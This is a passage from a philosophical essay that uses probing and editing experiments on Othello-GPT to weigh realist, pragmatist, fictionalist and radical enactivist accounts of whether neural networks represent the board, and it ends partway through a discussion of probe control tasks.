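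The probes suggest that the middle layers hold something close to this array, and the edits suggest that later layers use it to compute the output. The match is not exact, because the network gives some probability to illegal moves. Egan allows for this, noting that a hand calculator also computes addition only under idealisation. A complete theory proper would also need the steps by which the early layers build the array, and probes and edits do not reveal those steps.

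| In the function | In the gloss |
|---|---|
| An entry is 1 | The disc there belongs to the player to move |
| An entry is −1 | The disc there belongs to the opponent |
| An entry is 0 | The square is empty |
| A run of −1s becomes a run of 1s | Trapped discs change colour |
| Every entry changes sign | The turn passes to the other player |

In the earlier example, Black opened with C5 and a researcher then edited the encoding of D5, changing its entry in the array from −1 to 1. D3 became a likely output because the −1 at D4 now lay between D3 and the 1 at D5. This explains the new prediction just as well as the story about a white disc does. To get from "the entry for D5 is 1" to "the network represents a white disc on D5", we have to add that it is White's turn and that the array stands for an Othello board. The list of moves settles whose turn it is, but the calculation contains nothing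 about Othello.

### What the gloss adds

Suppose two chains of shops expand across a grid of streets by the rules of Othello, with shops changing hands when a rival traps them in a line. A planner records the openings with the sixty labels used for Othello moves, and the records happen to match Othello-GPT's training games exactly. A network trained on these records from Othello-GPT's starting weights would end up identical to Othello-GPT, but the planner would say that it represents shops.

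A realist can reply that content depends on where the data came from. Many philosophers hold that what people's thoughts are about depends on their surroundings as well as their brains. Similarly, the program that generated the training games was playing Othello, so the network's states are about Othello, however people find it convenient to describe them. The realist can accept from the example of the shops that the network alone does not fix the content, without accepting that our purposes do.

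Egan has a better argument, which uses cases where the surroundings stay the same. A frog has an inner state that makes it flick its tongue at flies. Philosophers who derive content from biological function have variously taken this state to mean "fly", "frog food" and "small dark moving thing". Egan thinks the choice depends on what a theorist wants to explain. "Fly" suits an account of the frog's place in its environment, and "small dark moving thing" suits an account of how its visual system works. Similarly, someone explaining how Othello-GPT names legal moves would say that a state represents a disc on E6, while someone working out how one layer affects the next might prefer to say that an entry is 1.

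Egan limits the contents we can assign to a system's states. We could interpret them as representing share prices only if they tracked share prices, which would take a miracle or a causal connection. But states usually covary with several things, and she thinks we can choose between these only on the basis of our explanatory interests. In her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, which summarises a later book, she adds that a mental state has accuracy conditions only relative to a gloss. Suppose again that the state for "E6 is mine" also occurs in a few unusual positions where the disc belongs to the opponent. Once we have chosen the gloss about the disc, we can count those cases as errors. Without that gloss, we can still say that the state has an unusual cause in those positions and leads to illegal predictions.

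In *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Mace and Roskies object that researchers cannot cleanly separate content from theory. Neuroscientists guess what a pattern of activity represents, use the guess to look for the vehicle, and then revise both. Mace and Roskies think it "disingenuous" to place content outside the theory when researchers rely on it so heavily to identify the vehicle. In the Othello work, for example, researchers found the linear encoding by changing the content they looked for.

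Egan agrees that content can guide a search. She discusses place cells, neurons in a rat's brain that fire when the rat is in a particular location. William Bechtel had argued that research on these cells aims to find out what they represent. Egan answers that the achievement is to specify what makes a cell fire and how its firing affects behaviour, and that "represents" then adds nothing of theoretical significance. She seems to be right about Othello, because the function still includes the discovery about "mine" and "yours", as the rule that every entry changes sign after each move.

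A reader commenting on Egan's precis raises the more difficult objection that choosing which correlations and mechanisms to study already reflects an interest in some ability, so interpretation enters the theory from the start. Egan replies that theorists describe the ability they want to explain in terms of knowing or representing, but that their explanation need not use those terms. This answers the charge of circularity, but the theory proper still contains pragmatic choices, even if it does not refer to discs. The network's 25 million parameters define one exact function, and the tidy function about the array is an approximation chosen by someone interested in Othello. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, also suspects that computation and content are more closely linked than Egan allows.

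### Representations as useful fictions

For Egan, a state needs only the right causal role and an assigned content to be a representation. A fictionalist thinks that, strictly speaking, nothing in the brain or the network represents anything, but that it is worth talking as if something did. Sprevak (2013), in *Fictionalism about Neural Representations*, sets out this position for cognitive science. Fictionalists hope to avoid having to explain how a physical state comes to have content, while keeping the talk of representations that eliminativists would have to give up.

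Kendall Walton's theory of make-believe helps explain how a fiction could be useful for prediction. Children playing in a wood might agree that every tree stump counts as a bear. The stumps then determine how many bears there are, so a child can be wrong about the number, and anyone who hears that three bears are standing by the stream can infer that there are three stumps there. A fictionalist can treat the board in Othello-GPT the same way. Researchers agree that certain activations count as a white disc on E6, and the network's activations then determine whether there is one.

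Sprevak raises two serious objections to fictionalism. He argues that it does not avoid the problem of explaining content, and that fictional representations cannot provide the explanations cognitive science needs. For Othello-GPT, the first objection would arise when someone had to say which activations count as which discs, and why. A fictionalist could borrow Egan's answer and appeal to the purpose of the explanation. The second objection is more serious. If a child pretending that stumps are bears trips over one, the stump causes the fall, not a bear. A fictionalist should likewise say that the activations explain the network's predictions, which is close to Egan's position. Egan herself rejects fictionalism because fictional objects cannot play causal roles.

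Ramstead and colleagues use "non-realist" for anyone who denies that neural representations exist or takes no position on whether they do. They list Egan and Dennett as instrumentalists or fictionalists, but later describe Egan's account as falling between realism and non-realism. The second description is more accurate, because Egan thinks representational vehicles are as real as genes.

They start from Egan's position but try to recover a stronger kind of content. They worry that she makes content so unimportant that her view comes close to radical enactivism. They rely on the free-energy principle, a mathematical framework in which a living thing persists by keeping to its typical states, and so behaves as if it were minimising surprise. A statistical boundary separates the organism's internal states from external states. For each state of the boundary, the average internal state corresponds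 to a probability distribution over external states. The same internal changes can therefore be described both physically and as the updating of "beliefs", meaning probabilities in the statistician's sense.

Ramstead and colleagues conclude that an organism's dynamics come with a semantics, so a scientist's interpretation does not have to supply one. They call this view "organism-centered fictionalism" because the external states in the organism's model need not correspond to anything real, but they regard it as consistent with a nuanced realism. They concede that the organism's "beliefs" are not true or false in the way sentences are, and that their account does not yet fully explain misrepresentation.

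This argument needs further support before it can apply to Othello-GPT, which does nothing to keep itself in existence and whose predictions did not affect the moves it received in training. The argument is also open to question for organisms. If a correspondence with probabilities exists wherever there is a boundary of the right kind, the correspondence does not show that the organism uses the probabilities as a model.

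### How researchers shape the patterns they find

In *Evaluating Neural Representations*, Mazviita Chirimuuta (2024) asks what neuroscientists gain by talking about representations, and sets aside whether representations exist. A neuron in the visual cortex fires because of activity in other neurons, chemical processes in the cell, signals from the eye and an object in the world. When neuroscientists say that the neuron represents an edge, they pick out the object as the relevant cause and ignore the steps in between. She compares this to explaining why a warbler migrates. A hormonal change triggers the flight, but an evolutionary biologist will mention the food at the bird's destination.

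Similarly, "the network represents E6 as white" leaves out the arithmetic between the list of moves and the activations, and picks out the fact about the game that matters for the next move. One difference is that no disc ever caused anything in Othello-GPT, but Chirimuuta's account can allow for this. She notes that a picture can represent a face that does not exist, so talk of representation does not require a causal chain from the thing represented.

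Chirimuuta calls her more general view of what scientists discover "haptic realism". Haptics is active touch, and she argues in *Making Things Simple, Making Simple Things* that scientists learn about complex things by handling and reshaping them. They breed model organisms in which some causal relationships are easier to see, and build artificial networks as proxies for brains. Burnston (2024), reviewing her book in *Mazviita Chirimuuta's The Brain Abstracted*, writes that she accepts that the resulting patterns are reproducible but denies that they are among the things that naturally exist in the world.

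The board encoding in Othello-GPT depends a good deal on choices made by Li and colleagues, who selected the game, the random training data and the three categories their probes looked for. Chirimuuta would say that these choices helped make the pattern, and that its neatness is no reason to think the network itself is divided up that way.

In *Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted*, Haueis reports two objections to Chirimuuta's view. Zoe Drayson argues that practical goals may affect how scientists acquire knowledge without affecting whether it is true of a world independent of them. Alexandros Constantinou and colleagues point out that handling a brain is a causal interaction, and ask whether that interaction depends on the mind too. Burnston adds that Chirimuuta simply assumes that deep networks are unintelligible, despite many attempts to find shorter descriptions of them.

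Her argument is weaker for Othello-GPT than for brains. Brains differ from one another and change constantly, whereas anyone with a copy of a trained network can repeat an experiment exactly. But researchers decide which games to use and which properties to probe for, and different choices might bring out a different pattern.

### The argument from success

The edits to Othello-GPT seem to be a problem for the view that the board is only a tool. Researchers predicted what the network would do on boards that no legal game can reach, and they were nearly always right. Realists about science often argue that such success would be a miracle if the theory behind it were not at least roughly true. Thomson and Piccinini (2018), in *Neural Representations Observed*, argue similarly that experimenters routinely observe and manipulate neural representations in brains, which are therefore as real as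 neurons. If that argument works for brains, it should be stronger for networks, where edits are far more precise.

Egan can answer that the vehicle explains the success. Whenever the description in terms of discs predicts the effect of an edit, so does the description in terms of 1s and −1s. The edits therefore support only what the two descriptions share, namely that the network has inner states that are organised in a certain way and have certain effects. They are not evidence that the encoding is about discs. For Othello this answer is convincing. Some interpretation is still needed, because we have to map activations to numbers. Egan calls these numbers mathematical contents, but sees little point in asking whether the structures really represent them. The important question is whether the mapping captures the causal organisation.

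The answer depends on there being a definite vehicle. Mace, in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, argues that realists like Egan have not justified this assumption. To show that a pattern of neural activity is real, neuroscientists need to find the same pattern again at another time, in another brain or with another instrument. They do this by averaging and smoothing away differences, and Mace thinks they have no basis beyond practical convenience for choosing which differences to ignore. She doubts that manipulating neural activity helps, because present methods are too coarse to show exactly which property of the brain had the effect.

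Researchers can set each activation in a network to any value, so coarseness is not an issue, but they still have to say which states count as the same. The editing methods of Li, Nanda and Baldwin produce different sets of activations, which we group together because a probe gives them the same label. Egan needs a way to group them that does not rely on the label. One possibility, which researchers could test, is to count two states as the same vehicle if the later layers respond to them in the same way.

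An instrumentalist can also point out that false models make good predictions. Ramstead and colleagues mention the ideal gas model and the Hardy–Weinberg model in genetics, neither of which is literally true. Some false theories have even made striking new predictions. Astronomers used Newton's theory of gravity, which physicists have since replaced with Einstein's, to work out where to look for Neptune.

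This answer works less well alone. We can usually explain why a false model succeeds. The ideal gas model treats molecules as if they took up no space, and it works when they are far apart because their volume then hardly matters. Its success shows that it is partly right. Similarly, the claim that Othello-GPT stores each square separately cannot be quite accurate, since Baldwin's edit to A1 also changed B2, but it is close enough to predict most edits. So a defender of the tool view has to say which part of the description explains its success, and the best candidate is again the vehicle.

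### Where the dispute with mild realism is verbal

In 2023 Bram van Dijk and colleagues took a pragmatic view of understanding in language models. They argued that we attribute understanding and intentions to other people because this lets us predict their behaviour without following the underlying mechanisms, and they asked when it would make sense to treat language models the same way. Their view is closer to Dennett's than to Egan's, because the attribution can be useful whatever the inner mechanism is.

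Egan's requirement is stricter, and she sums it up as "no vehicles, no representations". The vehicles must have a causal role in the ability that a theory explains. The one-layer network trained by Hazineh and colleagues usually predicts legal moves, so a mild realist could say that it keeps track of the board, with some noise. Egan would have to deny that the encoding of the board found by the probe serves as a representation in explaining those predictions, since the predictions do not depend on it. The disagreement is substantive, because an experiment on the inside of the network would settle the question for Egan but not necessarily for a mild realist.

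These views differ much less about a network in which edits do work. Mild realists and Egan both accept that the activations covary with the board, that later layers use them, and that these facts do not depend on anyone's interests. Both also accept that we can choose between successful descriptions according to our purposes. A mild realist will call the sentence "the network takes D5 to be white" true, Egan will call it a good gloss, and a fictionalist will call it a useful falsehood. If all three would assert the sentence in the same circumstances, withdraw it on the same evidence and draw the same predictions from it, their disagreement is verbal.

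A mild realist and Egan may still disagree about error. Suppose one researcher says the network is occasionally wrong about E6, and another builds the unusual positions into the content, so that the network is always right. If the list of unusual positions is long and has no pattern, the mild realist can say the second researcher has missed a simpler regularity that exists whether or not anyone cares about it. Egan can agree that the regularity exists and that the first description is more convenient, but she would not accept that the regularity by itself makes the network wrong.

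## What radical enactivists can accept

For Egan, Othello-GPT can be wrong about a disc only relative to a gloss that people find useful. Radical enactivists think that being right or wrong about anything depends on a practice of making claims, which people have and Othello-GPT lacks. They still accept most of the facts that others cite as evidence of representation and have no reason to dispute the results of the Othello experiments.

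### The hard problem of content

Hutto and Myin, in *Evolving Enactivism*, use "content" in a strict sense. A state has content only if it takes things to be some way that they might not be, and is therefore correct or incorrect. It need not resemble a sentence or a picture. "Basic" cognition is whatever minds do without public language or other shared symbols. This covers everything that animals do and much of what adults do, such as catching a falling leaf. Hutto and Myin argue that basic cognition has no content, in roughly these steps:

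1. Content requires a condition of correctness.
2. A scientifically respectable theory must explain this condition in terms of things that occur naturally. The most promising theories use covariation, matching structure and biological function.
3. Covariation and matching structure are common in nature, and neither includes a standard by which a state could be incorrect.
4. Biological function does provide a standard, but it is a standard for doing what helped an organism's ancestors survive, which is different from being true or accurate.
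5. These theories therefore fail to explain how basic minds could have content. Since we can explain what basic minds do without it, we have no reason to think they have it.

They call the difficulty of explaining content in natural terms the hard problem of content.

A suntan illustrates the third step, since it covaries with last month's weather but is never right or wrong about it. Someone could reply that natural information is more than covariation. As Roberts explains, Hutto and Myin answer that if information is only covariation, it is not content, and if it is something more, it looks like a basic property that nothing else explains. Some philosophers treat conscious experience as such a property.

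For the fourth step, Hutto and Myin use the frog that flicks its tongue at flies. The mechanism spread because it fed the frog's ancestors, so its function is to catch flies. But as Jerry Fodor wrote, "Darwin cares how many flies you eat", not under what description you eat them (quoted in Thompson's 2018 review of *Evolving Enactivism*). Hutto and Myin conclude that the frog targets the fly without representing it as a fly, as food or as anything else. They call this directedness without content "ur-intentionality". On their view, a frog that snaps at a pellet fails to feed itself but does not misrepresent the pellet.

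Hutto and Myin do think that people have thoughts with content. They suggest that our ancestors first learned to follow and imitate one another's attention, which they think requires no content. Communities then developed public symbols and norms for making claims, which made speakers accountable to how things are, whatever anyone said about them. Thompson complains that this is still only a proposal for an account. Hutto and Myin reply that the hard problem is impossible to solve only for theories that limit themselves to covariation, matching structure, and function, whereas theirs can also use anthropology and developmental psychology. This is a reasonable defence of their project, but they still ask rivals for a much more complete explanation than they have given.

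A realist can accept the third step and still resist the conclusion. Matthen, in *Critical Notice of Hutto and Myin Radicalizing Enactivism*, agrees that covariation is not content. Suppose Sally has one state that covaries with the truth of p and another with the truth of "if p then q". The covariation alone gives us no reason to expect her to come to believe q. People do draw such conclusions, because their states interact in ways that respect the logic of the information they carry. For Matthen, states have content when they belong to a system organised in this way, and the information itself may be nothing more than covariation.

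Othello-GPT does well by this standard, since its later layers combine the states of separate squares as the rules require, even on boards that no game can reach. An enactivist could answer that the states of a pocket calculator also interact as arithmetic requires, though few people think a calculator makes claims about numbers. But this answer will persuade only someone who already thinks content requires something like a claim.

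Much therefore depends on the strict definition of content, which some other enactivists reject. Thompson holds that perception and skilled action have content and are subject to norms, although they involve no inner representations. An object appears to an agent as relevant to what that agent needs and can do. Othello-GPT would not have content in this wider sense, because Thompson's enactivism starts from living things that generate and maintain themselves. He allows that an artificial agent or robot might one day be autonomous in this sense, but a network that only continues lists of moves is a poor candidate.

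### Using a match without representing it

To judge whether two drawings show the same shape, people often seem to imagine one shape turning until it fits the other. Lucia Foglia and Rick Grush argued that the brain must then contain a model that stands in for the shape and so represents it. Roelofs recounts in *Why Imagining Requires Content* (2018) that Hutto and Myin grant the model for the sake of argument but deny that it represents anything. On their view, the model is useful because it corresponds to the shape in certain ways and the person uses it in ways that suit that correspondence. Nothing in the person has to assume that the correspondence holds.

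They compare the model to someone who attends an event in another person's place. The substitute may need to be as tall or as witty as the absent person, but is not a description of that person. A key is perhaps a clearer example. It opens a lock because its shape matches the pins inside, but it is neither accurate nor inaccurate about the lock.

Roelofs accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that someone could use a match in this way without representing anything. He objects that Hutto and Myin have left out how the match arises and lasts. A person rotating a shape in imagination could easily start with the wrong shape or let it shrink as it turns. If people reliably avoid these errors, some process must check the model against the shape and adjust it when the two differ. The shape then sets conditions for the model, which is corrected when it fails to meet them. Roelofs thinks these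 are conditions of correctness in Hutto and Myin's own sense.

Roelofs changes their example so that an attendant watches the substitute all evening and steps in at every departure from the absent person's manner. The substitute could then be inaccurate all evening. He adds that content does explain why the match holds at all and why the attendant corrects some differences and ignores others.

Whether this objection applies to Othello-GPT depends on what counts as checking. Training improved the match between the encoding and the board, but the training algorithm only compared the model's predictions with moves. It never compared the encoding with a board, and it did not run after training ended.

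Something like correction may also happen inside the trained network. When Li and colleagues flipped a disc in one layer's encoding of the board, the next layer flipped it back, and Baldwin saw later layers repair a board encoding that his edits had disturbed. In both cases the encoding returned to agreement with the moves. But this does not show that anything in the network detected a mismatch. Each layer might simply add its own estimate of the disc, based on the moves, and these estimates might outweigh the edit.

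Researchers could test this by measuring what the next layer adds with and without the edit. If it adds the same amount, it is not responding to the mismatch. If it adds more when the encoding disagrees with the moves, and in the direction that removes the disagreement, the network has something closer to Roelofs's attendant. An enactivist might still refuse to call this content. A radio-controlled clock moves its hands when they disagree with a signal, and one could say the hands are right or wrong about the time only because people read them. Roelofs would need to explain why a person's mental image differs from the clock, or accept that the clock has content too.

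### What enactivists can grant about the board

Hutto and Myin's distinctions apply to the board encoding without much difficulty.

| What an enactivist can grant | What an enactivist must refuse to add |
|---|---|
| The activations covary with the colour of the disc on E6 | They have the content that the disc is white |
| The structure of the encoding matches the structure of the board | The encoding is an accurate or inaccurate picture of the board |
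| Later layers use the encoding to compute the predictions | Later layers consult it as someone consults a map |
| Describing the network in terms of a board predicts the effects of edits | The description reports what the network takes to be true |

Radical enactivists would also have to avoid the word "vehicle", which means something that carries content. Gärtner and Clowes (2017), in *Enactivism, Radical Enactivism and Predictive Processing*, report Hutto and Myin's view that if basic minds have no content, they have no vehicles of content. A radical enactivist can agree with Egan that the direction for E6 exists and affects the output, but would describe it only as part of a mechanism.

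All this may change only the vocabulary. Gärtner and Clowes examine Hutto's attempt to remove content from predictive processing, a theory on which the brain constantly predicts its own sensory input, and find that the theory explains no more without content than with it. Hutto and Myin also deny that the brain consults a map but allow that it exploits map-like properties. In *Tolerant Enactivist Cognitive Science*, Raleigh doubts that this difference will matter to science. He recommends a weaker position, that explanations in cognitive science need not mention representation but may do so where it helps.

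Raleigh seems right about the third row of the table. Saying that the later layers "use" the encoding leads to the same experiments as saying that they "consult" it. The other refusals concern truth and accuracy, and a realist thinks that enactivists there leave out something science needs. Coelho Mollo (2015), for example, argues that cognitive science relies on a kind of content that need not be involved in beliefs or desires. If he is right, the board encoding could have content even if Othello-GPT has no beliefs or desires.

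### Whether Dennett's view is acceptable

Dennett says little about inner states, so radical enactivists might find him congenial. In *The natural origins of content*, Hutto and Satne (2015) propose that several rival traditions should each explain part of how content arose. They assign beliefs and desires to Dennett's tradition and, like Dennett, regard them as states of whole people rather than of brain mechanisms.

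Slors (2015), in *Two Improvements to the Intentional Stance Theory*, reports Hutto and Satne's worry that Dennett's view may amount to "mere ascriptivism". If only someone who adopts the intentional stance can detect a belief, the belief may exist only from that person's point of view. Dennett replies that the stance picks out real patterns. Slors notes that Hutto and Satne don't discuss this reply and only point out that many philosophers remain unconvinced by it. This objection is weak, because the number of philosophers who agree has no bearing on whether "ten black, ten white" shortens the description of a frame of dots.

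Slors suggests a different basis for the reality of beliefs. An animal is directed at its food whether or not anyone ascribes this directedness to it. Human culture greatly extends this kind of directedness, because other people train us to respond to words, tools and rules as well as to food. When we ascribe beliefs, we are classifying these trained responses, which exist whether or not we classify them.

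Slors would also restrict who can adopt the intentional stance. Dennett holds that we can detect beliefs only by adopting the stance, so his explanation of what adopting it involves would be circular if it mentioned beliefs. Slors thinks we can avoid this circularity by describing what people do when they talk about one another's beliefs. But this is a human practice, so on his account animals could not adopt the stance, although Dennett thinks some do.

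Enactivists can therefore accept only part of Dennett's view. They can agree that there is a real pattern in what Othello-GPT does and that it does not have to consist of inner sentences. They cannot agree that a system counts as a believer whenever the intentional strategy predicts it well, because this would mean that clams, thermostats and networks can have false beliefs. After an edit to D5, an enactivist could use the sentence "the network takes D5 to be white" to predict an illegal move, but would have to treat the sentence as a useful fiction. Radical enactivists are thus realists about content within human practices of making claims and fictionalists about it everywhere else.

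Raleigh's discussion of Dennett's electronic calculator example may offer a way to soften this. Even if the numerals on the calculator's display have meaning only because people do arithmetic, explaining how it works may still require saying that one part subtracts and another carries the one. These parts get their content from human practice, as a printed sentence does, but Raleigh sees no reason why that content should be less genuine. Hutto and Myin could allow the same for Othello-GPT without giving up their account of where content comes from. The direction for E6 would be about a disc because people play Othello and researchers read the network's states in terms of the game. This would bring them close to Egan.

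### Is the network wrong after an edit?

The earlier edit to D5, in the game that opens with C5, makes the disagreement about correctness easier to judge. The disc is black in the actual game but white in the encoding, so the network predicts D3, an illegal move. Everyone can agree that this prediction breaks the rules of Othello, since people made those rules, but it is less clear that the network is wrong about D5.

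The standard for a correct prediction can change with the experimenter's purpose. Li and colleagues scored predictions against the edited board, so for them D3 is correct and C6, which is legal in the actual game, would be an error. Someone who wanted to continue the actual game would do the reverse. Both standards are sensible, but both depend on what somebody wants from the network, and a realist has to find one that doesn't.

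During training, the state labeled "D5 is mine" occurred when D5 belonged to the player to move, and it improved the predictions for that reason. A realist can say that this gave the state the function of occurring under that condition. After the edit, it occurs when D5 belongs to the opponent, so the network is wrong about D5, regardless of how the researchers score it. The error is still an error if a researcher caused it, just as a frog that snaps at a pellet is still fooled if someone threw the pellet on purpose.

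One could call the edited board a supposition rather than a mistaken record, but nothing known about Othello-GPT distinguishes the two. Raleigh points out that states can have content without being correct or incorrect. A drawing of a house can be used to record an existing house, plan a new one or ask whether any such house exists. It shows the same kind of house each time, but only the record can be inaccurate. The edited encoding might similarly mean "suppose D5 were white". However, only the researcher treats the edited board as hypothetical, and the network processes it like any other. Training also gave the encoding only one use, which was to track the moves of an actual game.

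Enactivists can accept everything in the realist's story about training except its last step. In their terms, the edit has put the network out of alignment with the game, but the network is not mistaken about anything. Roelofs sums up their view by saying that basic minds "can go wrong but cannot get it wrong". A dog that keeps searching where its food used to be is behaving in a way that no longer suits its surroundings, but it does not falsely believe that the food is there. Many things, such as a heart with an irregular beat, fail to perform their functions without being false.

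Raleigh argues that Hutto and Myin have less room for this reply than they suppose, because ur-intentionality depends on function as much as the realist's theory of content does. Both use function to separate cases where a state is doing its job from cases where it is not, and both therefore have the same difficulties:

- **History.** Hutto and Myin complain that a function derived from history has no causal power now. But ur-intentionality depends on the same history.
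- **Accidental copies.** Suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly Othello-GPT's weights. The new network would give the same results under every probe and edit, but it would have no training history, and so no function and no standard of error. Raleigh makes the point with Donald Davidson's story of a man formed by chance when lightning strikes a swamp.
- **Indeterminacy.** Function does not settle whether the frog's mechanism is for catching flies or for catching food. Similarly, training could have given a state in Othello-GPT the function of tracking the disc on D5 or merely of tracking whatever lowers the prediction error.

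Paul Pietroski invented creatures called kimus to show how odd the results of indeterminacy can be. A mutation gives one kimu an inner state that responds to red and makes it approach red things. Every morning it climbs a hill towards a red light, which keeps it away from predators called snorfs that pass below. Its descendants inherit the mutation. A theory based on function implies that the state is about the absence of snorfs, even if the living kimus have never seen one.

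Hutto and Satne say that indeterminacy does not matter for ur-intentionality, because ur-intentionality is not content. A realist can answer that the simplest kinds of content are indeterminate too, and that content becomes more precise in systems with richer abilities. I see no reason why only one side should be allowed to accept indeterminacy, so the problems with function are no reason to prefer the enactivist account.

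Radical enactivists would still refuse to count a failure of function as a falsehood. Roberts objects that if human perception has no conditions of correctness, it is hard to say how an illusion differs from seeing things as they are. Someone who takes a horse for a cow in poor light seems to have made a mistake before saying or thinking anything in words. An enactivist has to say that the person's response was unsuitable and that the mistake came with the judgement. That is easier to believe of a network, because networks give little impression of seeing anything.

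### Dennett's coin detector

Dennett would reject the question as both sides understand it. In "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987), he imagines a drinks machine with a device that detects American quarters. A quarter puts the device into a state he calls Q, and a metal slug of the same size and weight puts it into Q by mistake. The owner then ships the machine to Panama, where quarter-balboas happen to work equally well and people choose the machine because it accepts them. It now seems natural to say that Q means "quarter-balboa" and that an American quarter would produce an error.

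Nothing inside the device has changed. Dennett thinks the meaning of Q depends on what people use and keep the device for, and that there may be no answer for a machine that has just arrived. He also thinks that people and animals differ from the coin detector only in complexity. Natural selection takes the place of the owner, and it does not fix meaning any more exactly than an owner could. Once we know what a state does, how it came about and what it is good for, there is no deeper fact about its function to discover.

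Othello-GPT could undergo a similar change. Suppose a club uses the trained network, with its weights unchanged, to check positions. A player enters any position, a program writes it into the middle layers as Baldwin did, and the network lists the legal moves. If the club enters a board with a white disc on D5, D3 is the right answer, and the club would complain about a prediction that fitted some earlier list of moves instead. If the club came to rely on this service and kept the network because of it, Dennett would say that the standard of error had changed, though nobody could say exactly when.

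A realist could reply that the club has given the network a second function without removing the one it got from training. This seems a good reply when a researcher has edited D5. Dennett is right that training cannot settle which of two descriptions is correct if both fitted equally well throughout, as "D5 is mine" and "the moves so far leave D5 mine" did. But the edited state is wrong under both descriptions, because in the actual game D5 is black and the moves made it so. Training therefore gives us a reason to say that something has gone wrong in the network, even if it does not settle exactly what the network is wrong about. Dennett could accept this, since he denies only that there is some further fact behind it.

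### Language models and human practices

Enactivists and inferentialists have written more about language models than about networks that predict moves. Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, belong to an enactivist tradition closer to Thompson's than to Hutto and Myin's. They argue that strong claims about language models rest on two false assumptions. One is that a language is a complete thing that a model could capture, and the other is that data can contain everything essential to it. For them, language is an activity with three features that language models lack:

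- It is embodied. People who lose track of each other's meaning can point to things or fall back on experiences they share.
- It is participatory. One study they cite found that speakers in ordinary conversation ask for clarification about every 84 seconds.
- It is precarious. Living bodies have to keep acting to hold themselves together, and speakers can lose friends, jobs or standing through what they say.

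Birhane and McGann's main example is "algospeak", the substitute words people use on social media to discuss death or sex without triggering automatic filters, such as "unalive" for "dead". The new words spread because people urgently want to keep talking and can guess what others mean. Birhane and McGann think that a language model might swap words if prompted, but that it would not invent a vocabulary to keep a conversation going, because the conversation would not matter to it.

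Some of Birhane and McGann's evidence is out of date. They describe a 2023 version of ChatGPT that lost track of a conversation, and cite a test in which more than 90% of about a thousand jokes were the same 25. Current models often ask users what they mean and can follow very long exchanges. But Birhane and McGann's central argument does not depend on such failures, because they hold that fluent text could never show that a system has anything at stake.

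They also deny any reliable relationship between the real world and the way a model generates text, which is more than a radical enactivist needs to deny. Gurnee and Tegmark could decode the coordinates of cities from Llama-2's activations, so at least some of its states covary with where the cities are. Hutto and Myin could accept that result and deny only that the covariation amounts to content.

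*Asymmetric Communication* reaches a similar conclusion from Robert Brandom's inferentialism. Brandom explains the content of a claim by its role in giving and asking for reasons. To assert something is to take on a commitment that others can challenge, and to understand an assertion is to keep track of what follows from it and whether the speaker is entitled to it. This practice explains what a sentence represents, so an inner representation cannot be the source of the practice, however rich the world model is.

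The paper also uses Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely conforming to one. Someone who follows a rule can be asked to justify a move and can accept correction. By this test, Othello-GPT nearly always conforms to the rules of Othello but does not follow them, so it would make no sense to accuse it of cheating when it predicts an illegal move.

For the same reason, *Asymmetric Communication* holds that no behavior could show that a system makes commitments. Having commitments depends on the system's position in a practice, as being a club member does, rather than on an ability that a test could detect. Ashery and colleagues have observed groups of language models developing shared conventions, but the paper regards these as stable patterns that become norms only if people treat them as norms. New results about what models can do therefore can neither refute the paper's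 claim nor support it. The paper leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems the required position.

These arguments apply differently to Othello networks and language models. A program generated the random games as lists, which contained no claims for the network to learn from. An enactivist will find only covariation, matching structure and use there, and whatever content the network gets from the people who study it. The championship games are slightly different because they are human records, and a scorekeeper who wrote down the wrong square made a false record. But nobody would say that training on these records made the network a scorekeeper, so training on data with content is evidently not enough to give a system's own states content.

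A language model's training text consists largely of things people said to one another, many of them true or false. Handling such text is not enough for content, since a photocopier does that too. But Slors's version of the enactivist story requires that other people set a learner up to respond appropriately to words, and developers arguably do this when they train a model on human writing and then on people's judgements of its answers. An enactivist could object that a child is already directed at food, faces and toys before people set it up in this way, whereas a language model has no such beginnings. Hutto and Myin do build content on this basic directedness, which they call ur-intentionality. But they offer this as an account of how content arose among humans, and it would take a further argument to show that content could not arise in any other way.

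A realist and a radical enactivist would therefore rank the evidence in opposite orders. Othello-GPT is the realist's best case, because the rules determine what each edit should do and the edits nearly always do it. For an enactivist, a language model is the more serious candidate, even though its encodings are harder to interpret and edits to them are harder to score. More precise edits to a board would not change the enactivist's ranking. The more relevant questions would be whether a language model withdraws a claim when someone shows that it is false, whether it then gives up what followed from the claim, and whether people come to hold the model itself to what it has said.

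## Whether the pattern is in the network or in the decoder

Realists and radical enactivists disagree about what the board encoding in Othello-GPT means, but both accept that it is in the network. A sceptic could object that the pattern may be in the decoder instead, because researchers train each probe on thousands of correct answers, and a probe that is powerful enough might compute the board itself.

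### A mind-reader who knows German

Goedecke, in *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind*, illustrates the worry with his own German, which is too poor for him to pick out the verbs in a text. A mind-reader who knows German could still find a pattern in his brain that occurs whenever he sees a verb, by combining his brain's responses to particular strings of letters. The pattern would be reliable, but all the knowledge of German would be the mind-reader's. Goedecke compares this to saying that a row of zeros encodes the prime numbers because you can pick out the zeros in prime positions. He concludes that the more sophisticated a probe is, the less we should trust it.

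The zeros carry no information about primes, but his brain does carry information about the letters on the page, which largely determine which words are verbs. A network that stored only the list of Othello moves would be like his brain, because the moves determine the board. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, cites a general result that no representation carries more information about something than the input it came from. So Othello-GPT cannot add to the information about the board that the moves already carry. It can only do some of the work of calculating the board, which leaves less for a decoder to do, and the question is how much of that calculation it has done.

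*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) reports that Li and colleagues' non-linear probes misclassified 1.7% of squares in the trained network and 26.2% in a copy with random weights. The random network probably just passed on the moves, and the probes could reach almost 74% accuracy from those without the network having learned anything. About 46% of squares are empty on average, and the list of moves shows which ones, so a decoder that identified the empty squares and guessed the colour of every disc at random would be right about 73% of the time.

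### Weak probes and control tasks

The simplest precaution is to use a weak probe. A linear probe cannot work through a sequence of flips, so if it recovers the board, the network must have done most of the computation. But even a weak probe can memorise a lot when it has hundreds or thousands of adjustable weights.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their own abilities as well as their materials. To measure a probe's own contribution, they give it a control task with random labels. If the real task is to identify parts of speech, the control task assigns each word an arbitrary tag, so that every occurrence of "dog" might count as an adverb. Nothing about the language explains these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. They then calculate

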